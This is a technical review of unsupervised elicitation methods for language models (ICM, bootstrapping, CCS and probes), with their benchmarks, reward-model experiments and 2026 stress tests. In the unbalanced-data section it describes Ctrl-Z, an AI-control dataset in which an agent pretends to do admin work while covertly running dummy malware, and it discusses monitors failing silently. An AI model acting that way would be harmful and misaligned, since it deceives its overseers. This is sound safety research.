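P(D) is mutual predictability. For each claim xᵢ, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the label yᵢ. The logarithms of these probabilities are added up:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

The highest possible value of P(D) is 0, when the model is certain of every label. If the model gives three labels a probability of 90% each, P(D) is −0.32. If reversing one of them lowers its probability to 10% and that of the other two to 60%, P(D) falls to −3.32. The score is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can work out from the examples.

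I(D) counts contradictions. Two solutions to one problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and "reply A is better than reply B" contradicts "reply B is better than reply A". Without this term, ICM could label every claim true, because a model that has read a long run of "True" labels is likely to predict another. When Wen and colleagues removed the term, ICM did this almost every time on a task that compares pairs of replies, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions.

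The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers U by 2, the same amount as a drop in the probability of a single label from 90% to about 86%. This weak penalty helps to explain why maximising U alone left many contradictions and why ICM also repairs them directly.

CCS only compares the two halves of one question, while mutual predictability links the labels of different questions. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presents this as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' finding that many features besides truth are consistent. It is only a partial answer, because labels for whether each claim mentions an animal would also be mutually predictable if the model noticed the rule. ICM depends on the wording of the prompt, such as "more helpful and harmless",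 to point the model towards the intended concept.

### The search

There are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to label 2,560 claims true or false, so ICM searches for a good set of labels one claim at a time.

1. Choose eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim. It can be one that already has a label, so ICM can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims that share a constraint with a labelled one are much more likely to be chosen.
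3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the other labelled claims.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways to label the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
5. If U has risen, keep the new set. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.

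The first version of the paper illustrates step 4 with sums. The set contains "5 + 5 = 8", wrongly labeled true, and "3 + 4 = 7", correctly labeled true. ICM then draws "5 + 5 = 10", which the model also labels true. The two claims about 5 + 5 can't both be true, and labeling "5 + 5 = 8" false fits better with the label on "3 + 4 = 7". ICM therefore accepts the new label and changes the old one to false.

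Accepting a worse set early lets the search escape a bad start. The temperature at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. If the logarithm is natural, ICM accepts a set that scores 2 lower about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% of the time at the thousandth.

Adding a claim usually lowers U even when its label is right, because the log probability it adds is negative. At α = 50, a new label with a probability of 90% lowers U by 5.3 if the other probabilities don't change. By the thousandth step, ICM would accept such a label less than 2% of the time, compared with 19% at α = 20. Wen and colleagues lower α to 30 or 20 when the search rejects too many labels. They judge this by the speed of the search, without validation labels, so their choice of α doesn't leak gold labels, unlike the tuning of the unsupervised parsers.

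Starting the search with eight random labels worked better than the alternatives tested. With no starting labels, the model performed close to chance, and starting with random or zero-shot labels for every claim often left the search stuck at a poor solution. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconception questions fell only moderately.

### What the comparators could use

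The three main benchmarks were GSM8K-verification (is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct?), TruthfulQA (is this answer to a question that invites a misconception correct?) and Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless?). Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two. The training sets had 2,560 examples each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca.

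| Comparator | Information available to it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A carefully designed prompt that makes a pretrained model behave like an assistant, and no labels | Baseline |
| Commercial chat model | Extensive human feedback from its developer, but no labelled examples in the prompt | Baseline |
| Gold labels | Labelled examples from the same task, in the prompt or for fine-tuning | Skyline |
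| Human labels | The same, but with labels from human annotators | What ordinary human supervision achieves |

The prompts contained as many labelled examples as the model could read at once. For Alpaca, this was 160, or about 8% of the training set. Fine-tuning could use more, up to a few thousand.

The chat model shows how well a general-purpose assistant does without further help. To illustrate how much supervision such models receive, Wen and colleagues cite Llama 2's chat models, which learned from nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million human preferences. But to their knowledge, the Llama chat model had not trained directly on these tasks, so ICM's large lead over it is little evidence of what task-specific labels could achieve.

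The gold labels for GSM8K came partly from a model. Wen and colleagues checked the final answer and also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compare the intermediate steps with the reference solution. For Alpaca, the test labels were the majority vote of four people, while the human training labels came from one person per example.

### Results

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy | ICM compared with labelled training |
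|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification, 8B model | 48% | Matched gold labels |
| TruthfulQA, 8B model | – | Moderately below gold labels |
| TruthfulQA, 70B model | 60% | Matched gold labels |
| Alpaca, 70B model | 50% | Well above human labels |
| Author gender | About 65% | Matched gold labels at 80%; human annotators got 60% |

The TruthfulQA test set had 1,000 answers. If they were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.3 points, but the real error is probably larger because several answers belong to the same question. A match here therefore means that the accuracies with ICM and gold labels were within a few points of each other.

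Wen and colleagues take the improvement from 8B to 70B as a sign that ICM works better on more capable models, which have more knowledge to elicit. Two sizes of one model on one dataset are weak evidence for a trend, though their later reward models also improved with size.

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM matched gold labels only because wrong labels in a prompt do little harm. They reversed some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and ICM's labels gave much better results. They suspect that ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task and so hurt its performance less than random ones. ICM also beat training on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model.

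The gender task tested an ability in which language models far exceed people. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be by the man. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the labels did not depend on anyone's guesses. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy on 100 test pairs. Their labels for 48 training examples were only 53.8% accurate, so a prompt containing them was little better than one with random labels. Beating that prompt was easy, so matching the 80% accuracy reached with gold labels is stronger evidence that the model had the ability and that ICM could elicit it.

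The gap between zero-shot and gold-label accuracy on this task may be smaller than it looked, however. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measured about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with gold labels, a gap of 3 points compared with 15 in the original experiment. They did not know why the gaps differed, but suspected a difference in prompt format. If their figures are right, a method that matches gold labels on this task is only slightly more accurate than zero-shot prompting.

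### Which part of the score matters

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success. Removing the consistency term often left the best result unchanged but made results less stable, because more runs gave every example the same label.

Fabien Roger, who compared CCS with random probes in 2023 and later co-authored the ICM paper, tested the idea on probes. In the comments on a forum post of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, he described searching for consistent labels, such that a linear probe trained on some of the examples could predict the labels of the rest (cross-validation). With 100 unlabelled examples and activations from Llama 2 13B, this search recovered close to 100% of the gap on most of the standard truth-probing datasets he tried. As in the CCS experiments, he used labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true".

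A follow-up by researchers Roger was mentoring found that CCS did about as well as this more elaborate probe. Both methods favour labels that divide the activations into two widely separated groups. Roger concluded that simple methods do surprisingly well on easy datasets and became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another commenter, who had been replicating the project, thought that the consistency rules and the words describing each task mattered more.

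### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve, based on an imagined person who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and the gold label always favoured that poem. The instructions were only to pick the better poem. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing.

The model can presumably recognise the word "sun", so ICM's failure was in identifying the intended concept, as when label-free probes sorted film reviews by an added word. Labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun would probably be highly predictable, because the rule is simple, but nothing in the prompt or the eight random starting labels leads the search towards them. ICM may have found labels that reflect the model's own idea of a good poem, which would match the gold labels about half the time if a poem's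 quality is unrelated to whether it mentions the sun.

Wen and colleagues say a concept like this isn't "salient" to the model. They also say that people still need to describe the task for ICM and should check whether the model has interpreted the description as intended. In the poem task, a few gold labels could reveal the preference, but no amount of unlabelled data could.

The task is a limited test of the more worrying case, in which the model knows both the truth and what people want to hear. A popular false belief can be coherent, salient and a natural reading of the prompt, so ICM could confidently choose it. Roger wrote in his comments that his optimism about the method would depend on how well it handled such cases.

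### Checks for leaked labels

The results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true" to Wen and colleagues, who worried that they had accidentally trained on the gold labels. To guard against this, they repeated the experiment on several datasets, ran ICM on a new copy of the data without labels, and had one co-author independently reproduce the findings with different code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The chance-level result on the poems is further evidence against a leak, since leaked labels would have raised it.

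These checks would catch labels that reached the model directly, but the consistency rule on TruthfulQA could leak them indirectly. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in the ICM experiments required two answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they differed. For a question with six answers, this leaves two of the 64 possible labellings, so if the model is sure about one answer, the rule determines the labels of the other five.

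Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. The answers "London", "Rome", "Moscow" and "Saint Petersburg" are all wrong, so the rule requires the model to label them all true or all false. Labeling them all true would be absurd, so one obviously wrong answer lets the model label all four correctly. A dataset with no gold labels could still contain these groups.

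How much this helped ICM is unclear. Removing the consistency term lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, so the leak probably can't account for most of the gain, but it makes the match with gold labels on that benchmark less convincing. GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem, because the GSM8K rule depends only on the numerical answers and the Alpaca rule only on the order of the two replies.

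The model might also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not search Llama's pretraining data, but they pointed out that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and that they had rewritten GSM8K and TruthfulQA as true-or-false tasks. The low zero-shot scores are weak evidence against contamination, since a model that doesn't understand the format could score low even if it had memorised the answers.

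### Reward models for Claude

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies with higher scores. Companies usually train reward models on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on ICM's labels and compared them with ones trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production.

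In the first version of the paper, Claude 3 Haiku used ICM to label about 6,000 pairs of replies. An initial reward model trained on these labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and the final reward model was trained on the resulting labels. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the human-supervised model scored 72.2%. Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons between the two, as scored by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

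Anthropic's released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant. The released version had trained for much longer, on far more data and with a better reward model. The human-supervised assistant was therefore a fair comparison at the same training effort, but it was far below what human supervision could achieve.

The revised paper repeats the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of replies. Because ICM's prompts can't hold thousands of long replies, Wen and colleagues used a different procedure:

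1. The model labels every pair, and a repair step makes contradictory labels agree with the most confident one.
2. The researchers divide the data into several parts. For each part, they fine-tune a model on all the others and use it to relabel that part.
3. They repair contradictions again, fine-tune the model on the new labels and repeat.

This version still predicts each label from the others, but it drops the step-by-step search and the test for accepting worse sets of labels. It also starts from the model's own labels for every example, a starting point that had often trapped the original search. Its success therefore supports the general approach more than the algorithm used in the rest of the paper.

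The two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants had similar average scores from the reward model behind Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained without human labels learned faster and scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on mathematics and coding. The first version's abstract claimed that both the reward model and the assistant "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". The revised abstract claims that the assistant matches its counterpart on average. The two versions used different models, amounts of data and judges, so the new result doesn't show that the first was wrong.

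Tests of the reward models on RewardBench help explain the change. The table compares ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs with training on human labels.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM's average accuracy | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Compared with 512 human labels | ICM ahead by 15.2% | ICM ahead by 6% |
| Compared with 5,000 human labels | ICM slightly ahead | ICM behind |

On two hard parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Wen and colleagues attribute this to what the model already knew. Good labels can teach a model something new, especially in areas such as mathematics, while ICM can only draw on abilities the model already has.

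### Few labels and fallible labels

The Claude 4 Sonnet results show how much a skyline depends on the number of labels used to train it. The same ICM reward model beat a skyline trained on 512 human labels but fell short of one trained on 5,000. ICM would therefore be the better choice for someone who can afford only a few hundred labels, but not for someone who already has thousands of good ones.

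Labels specify which task the model should perform, and enough of them can also improve its ability to perform it. The 160 examples in an Alpaca prompt probably mostly specify the task. Matching such a skyline is good evidence that ICM identified the right task, which CCS often failed to do, but it doesn't show that the model had reached its limit. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that performance from gold-label fine-tuning kept improving with about ten times more data.

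Human labels can also fall short because annotators make errors. As with the older ceilings based on annotator agreement, a classifier can match people's verdicts more often than another person does. If each annotator picks the better reply 75% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect classifier would agree with a four-person vote like Alpaca's about 84% of the time (with ties broken at random), while a fifth annotator would agree with the vote only about 67% of the time. A model trained on many single-annotator labels can average out some of the random errors, but it will learn any errors that annotators share. ICM can avoid those shared errors unless the model has learned them from its pretraining text.

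On the gender task, Wen and colleagues could compare ICM with both gold and human labels because the bloggers had reported their own gender. A developer asking a future model whether a complex plan is safe would have only fallible human labels for both training and testing.

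## Tests with more labels and harder datasets, 2026

ICM matched gold labels on benchmarks with balanced answers and few distractions, with training sets of at most 2,560 examples. Two studies in 2026, by largely the same researchers, changed these conditions. In January, Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler label-free methods also came close to gold labels at that size, but fell behind when the supervised models trained on about 30,000 examples. In February, Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on data with prominent distractions, unbalanced answers, or questions that have no correct answer, and found that no method did reliably well on any of the three.

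### Simpler methods than ICM

ICM searches for labels that are mutually predictable and free of contradictions, but in the process it also fills the prompt with examples and reuses the model's own predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues used these simpler parts, without the search for mutual predictability, to build low-compute methods.

- Random few-shot prompting puts training examples in the prompt and marks half of them true and half false at random. This shows the model the format and subject of the task but not the answers.
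- Bootstrapping uses the model's zero-shot answers to some training questions as the examples in prompts about other questions. The new answers then become the examples for another round. The main results use two rounds, with eight examples per prompt and then 128.
- Enforced consistency corrects contradictory predictions on the training set before the model reuses them.

On Alpaca, for instance, the model scores "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" separately, and a score above 0 counts as true, so with scores of 2.0 and 1.5 both claims count as true. The consistency rule marks the higher-scoring claim true and the other false, which also cancels any general tendency to answer "true". On GSM8K, the rule accepts each problem's highest-scoring solution and any others that reach the same number, and rejects the rest.

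Shrivastava and colleagues did not apply the rule to test questions, because a real question might come with only one proposed answer. Each problem in the GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong solution, so applying the rule would have replaced judging a single solution with the easier task of choosing between two.

They tested each method by prompting and by fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, the model labelled 512 training examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512. The table gives the share of the gap to gold labels that the methods recovered, as a range over datasets.

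| Label-free method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold labels in the prompt. With random few-shot prompting as the baseline, prompting methods have less than one point of headroom on Alpaca, too little to tell a good method from a mediocre one. GSM8K has more headroom. Four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and gold labels raised it to about 68%, so correct labels accounted for about 7 of the 17 points gained.

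Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with enforced consistency did almost as well as fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM. However, bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, because the model reads the existing labels before choosing each new one. Their results therefore show that a separate search for mutual predictability is unnecessary on these benchmarks, but they don't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant.

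*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such different procedures do similarly well. It treats bootstrapping, ICM and debate between models as ways of increasing coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. The pretrained model acts as a prior, and the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under that prior. The paper shows that self-improvement succeeds when the prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. It calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels. On this account, a label-free method depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and gold labels can correct the model where its prior is wrong.

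### Training on 30,000 labels

GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times more labelled examples than the original ICM experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points of accuracy. The simple label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

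The collapse probably came from the model training repeatedly on its own predictions, because it did not happen when Shrivastava and colleagues generated one fixed set of labels and trained only on that. But with consistent zero-shot predictions, fixed labels gave much worse results on the small training sets than repeated relabelling did. With the other methods, the large training sets brought no improvement even when the labels were fixed.

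As with PGR, a higher skyline lowers the fraction of the gap recovered. If an untrained model scores 50% and a label-free method scores 79%, raising the skyline from 80% to 90% lowers the fraction from 97% to 73%.

Which skyline is better depends on what it should measure. Shrivastava and colleagues think that long fine-tuning runs teach the model something new. If so, part of the extra 10 points comes from abilities the model didn't have before fine-tuning. The same concern applies to the strong ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns and colleagues took to represent everything the strong model knows. But the extra labels may also have elicited abilities that 2,000 examples did not, and test accuracy can't separate the two effects.

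Reporting the skyline at several training-set sizes, as Shi and colleagues did for parsers, would help readers see how many labels a supervised method needs to match a label-free one. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the large training sets. It might have kept up with gold labels better than the simple methods did, although they thought it might also fall behind.

### Gender prediction and prompt format

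Headroom on gender prediction fell from 15 points in the original ICM experiment to 3, mostly because the zero-shot baseline was higher. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a baseline of 75% instead of 65%, and suspected that the prompt format was partly responsible, since they had found a flaw in the format used in the original code.

The original prompts ended with a space. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so text that ends in a space is rare in the training data except before numbers. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the model "The capital of France is", it continued with "Paris". When they added a space at the end, it continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more. The slight zero-shot improvement doesn't obviously explain all of the 10-point difference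 in the zero-shot baseline.

The two sets of figures also can't be mixed. ICM's 80%, measured with the old format, would count as recovering 167% of the gap in the new figures. Shrivastava and colleagues show the original ICM scores next to their own and warn that the old format may have lowered the original scores.

If the model already scores 75% when asked directly, as in the new baseline, most of the superhuman ability that ICM elicited in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* appears without any elicitation method. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold few-shot prompting. Random few-shot prompting did much worse than zero-shot on this task, so examples with wrong labels can hurt performance.

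### Reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the official code on batches of 256 examples. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled the whole batch. On gender prediction, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings were the same as in their paper. Other researchers reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

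Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires labels, so Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report that figure. Burns and colleagues had treated early stopping on gold labels as cheating for the same reason. The failed runs cast more doubt on the stability of ICM's search than on the general claim that pretrained models can label these benchmarks well, which the bootstrapping results support independently.

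ICM also needs a lot of computation. Each step recomputes the probability of every label chosen so far, so labelling n examples requires at least about n²/2 runs of the model. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H200 graphics processors, labelling 256 examples took hours. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of examples.

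On TruthfulQA, Shrivastava and colleagues kept the consistency rule that leaks gold labels, so their scores on that dataset may also be too high. They describe another way the labels leak that is specific to ICM. A prompt that marks several contradictory answers true is an unusual input for the model, so mutual predictability pushes the search towards marking them all false, which is correct.

### The methods and skylines in the harder tests

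Shrivastava and colleagues had run their tests under what they called idealised conditions, with roughly balanced training sets, an objective answer to every question and no feature more prominent than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without each of these properties.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a model or probe on easy examples that people can label, in the hope that it will also work on harder ones. The researcher is assumed to have a pretrained language model, unlabelled examples of a difficult task, and labelled examples of an easier one.

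| Method | Data used |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, random probe | None |
| Random and bootstrapped few-shot prompts | Hard examples without labels |
| CCS and PCA probes | Hard examples without labels |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Probe trained on the CCS loss and easy labels together | Both of the above |
| Gold few-shot prompt (skyline) | Hard examples with gold labels |
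| Supervised probe (skyline) | Hard examples with gold labels |

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, and used bootstrapping as a cheaper substitute.

Some of the label-free methods still benefited from labels, because Canavan and colleagues chose the sign of each unsupervised probe by its AUROC on labelled data. They also took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K. This may have favoured CCS over the supervised probe, which might work best at a different layer, so the probe skyline may be a little low.

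Labels can also enter when the data is built, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains for a method that uses pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. The method takes the difference dᵢ between the two activations in each pair and finds the main direction of these differences from the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the statements changes the sign of dᵢ but not dᵢdᵢᵀ, so the direction doesn't depend on which statement is true. But someone had to know the facts to write the pairs, and the method still needs labels to choose the sign and compute the final score. The paper therefore calls its direction label-free up to sign, given the paired design. Canavan and colleagues similarly used labels to build the GSM8K data in the harder tests, selecting one correct and one incorrect solution per problem.

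### Features more prominent than truth

In one set of experiments, Canavan and colleagues took two solutions to a GSM8K problem, added a distraction to one at random, and asked Llama 3.1 8B which solution was better. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentions that a professor gave the answer reached by the solution with the distraction, similar to the character's opinion that Farquhar and colleagues had added to their prompts. Other versions add exclamation marks and other punctuation, or put the solution in the past or future tense.

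| Distraction | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| Different tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues attribute the differences to salience, since the model probably represents a professor's opinion more strongly than the tense of a sentence. Another factor may be that an opinion, unlike punctuation, is normally useful evidence. Only the gold labels show that this professor is right just half the time, so part of the gap to the skyline measures what the labels reveal about the professor rather than about mathematics.

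They report that the accuracy of all methods dropped when a distraction was highly salient, which would include the supervised skylines. In that case, missing labels don't explain all of the loss, and the gap between a method and its skyline measures their effect better than the raw drop does. For example, if a method falls from 80% to 65% while its skyline falls from 90% to 80%, the method has lost 15 points, but the gap has widened by only 5. Even a researcher with labels would lose the other 10 points, perhaps because the professor's answer makes the truth harder to read from the activations.

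The other datasets have natural distractions. LIAR contains political statements with one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labeled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt states which property to judge, and a label-free method has no other information about which property is the target.

On LIAR, every method's predictions followed political leaning when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate, all the methods except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than the statement's accuracy. On Civil Comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. ICM also relies on the prompt to identify the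 intended concept, so it may have the same problem, but nobody has run it on these datasets.

### Unbalanced training sets

Researchers who look for rare failures in AI systems will mostly have examples of normal behaviour. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences from an earlier experiment on controlling AI agents. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tries to complete a system administration task. In the malicious ones, it pretends to do so while downloading and running dummy malware. Each sequence has ten steps, and the training and test sets share no tasks. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

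When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that depended on the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use the training set, so the imbalance did not affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, even though its only labels were for statements comparing two numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached on balanced data.

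The supervised probe stops being a skyline when every training example is safe. Normalisation makes the average activation zero for both halves of the contrast pairs, so the differences dᵢ between the halves also average zero. All the labels are the same, so the probe's loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−θ·dᵢ)). This function is convex, which means that its average is at least its value at the average of the dᵢ:

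average of log(1 + exp(−θ·dᵢ)) ≥ log(1 + exp(0)) = log 2

A probe with all its weights at zero achieves a loss of log 2. Training therefore can't improve on a probe that gives every sequence the same score, and any ability of the trained probe to rank sequences must come from what is left of its random starting weights. Consistent with this, Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the sign of these supervised probes, as they did for random probes.

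When 99% of the sequences are safe, the labels provide only a little information, because a training set with every available safe sequence would have about 18 malicious ones. A low score for the supervised probe then shows that the training data lack examples of the behaviour, and is weak evidence about whether the activations contain the information. A probe trained on balanced data would test this better, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much the imbalance lowers performance.

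Even the balanced skyline may be misleading on this dataset. The original experiment replaced some suspicious commands with commands from a weaker model. After filtering, 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from the weaker model, and none of the malicious ones do. A supervised probe could score well by recognising the weaker model's style, something the easy-to-hard probe could not have learned from statements about numbers.

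Label-free methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the study on Anthropic's blog, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

The results on GSM8K were less predictable. CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, but at least as well when every solution was incorrect. In theory, normalisation should have removed the truth feature in both cases. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as much more obviously wrong than others, so that part of the feature survives as variation between them, but the experiments don't test this. A researcher without labels would not know which case applied.

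### Questions without an answer

An ideal method would give low confidence to questions that are too hard or too ambiguous for a model to answer. To test this on Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with statements of political values, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each statement into an answer to a question and to filter out claims that are objectively right or wrong. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and political claims in between.

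The skylines had to account for claims with no answer. The gold few-shot prompt labelled the political claims "indeterminate". The supervised probe was trained on gold labels for mathematics and a target of 0.5 for political claims. For a political claim with predicted probability p, the loss is then −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pulls the scores of these claims towards 0.5. Training this probe requires knowing which examples have no answer as well as the answers to the others, so the gap to this skyline measures the effect of lacking both kinds of information.

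Canavan and colleagues measured the AUROC on the GSM8K solutions alone, together with a quantity they call relative confidence. Let G be the scores on GSM8K, P the scores on political claims, and μ_G and μ_P their averages. Relative confidence is

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores. These invented cases show how the measure behaves.

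| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 1 |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 0.5 |
| Half +1, half −1 | All +2 | 0.33 |

Some label-free and easy-to-hard methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. The methods were therefore nearly as confident about political values as about mathematics, or more so.

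The three methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, the most obvious division in the data. An ensemble of PCA probes with weights from easy labels did poorly on the mathematics itself. Bootstrapping judged the mathematics well but, according to the summary by Canavan and colleagues, marked all the politically liberal answers correct. A benchmark with only answerable questions would not have revealed this failure. The supervised probe, by contrast, had good accuracy on mathematics and gave political claims middling scores.

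### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two ideas for making label-free methods more robust. The first was to combine many predictors, in case one of them tracks truth even when the most prominent one doesn't. The second was to use easy labels to pick the right concept from those that label-free training finds in the hard data.

Their ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. In the label-free version, each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise, so that probes with opposite signs don't cancel out. In the version with easy labels, a probe's weight is proportional to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), with AUROC measured on the easy dataset. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

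Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed accuracy rather than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid the distraction on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence worsened results on GSM8K with the professor's answer. Cluster normalisation, which had raised CCS by 21 points in a similar test by Laurito and colleagues, did not appreciably improve results on that dataset either.

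The easy-to-hard probe did best where the training data were unbalanced, but only on the larger model. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in preliminary tests. Two model sizes aren't enough to show whether labels on easy examples become more useful as models improve. A researcher who can label easy examples should at least include such a probe as a comparator, because on Ctrl-Z with the 70B model it beat every method that learned from the unbalanced data.

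### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit their knowledge. They acknowledge that mixing mathematics with political claims is unrealistic, and that the abrupt difference between the two led some methods to sort examples by dataset. For unbalanced data, they suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier and using them to resample a balanced training set, but they did not try this. The rough labels could also follow a distracting feature.

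Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that a method validated on easy benchmarks could fail silently where no labels exist. For example, if a label-free method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice failed, the failure might stay hidden until it caused serious harm. They recommend building evaluation datasets around the difficulties of the intended use, and caution that passing their own tests would not guarantee success either.

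A reader of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues raised a related concern, that developers would make the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. Someone replied under the post with a higher standard, saying a technique would be exciting if it solved 90% of the problem on a range of stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between benchmarks and real use.

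### Recovering judgements under new instructions

A probe trained with labels can also perform worse when the question is reworded. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained a linear probe on labelled judgements of whether a proposed answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.815 when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct and 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was incorrect. They then corrected the probe without using labels for the new wording.

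1. Give the model the same question and proposed answer under several instructions, such as to reply "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B". Subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another.
2. Find the few directions along which these differences vary most. The median number was eight. Call the matrix of these directions E.
3. Remove the part of the probe's weights w that lies along them, which gives (I − EEᵀ)w, where I is the identity matrix.

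For instance, if w is (3, 4) and the only direction in E is (0, 1), the corrected weights are (3, 0). Changes the instruction makes along the second axis then have no effect on the probe's output.

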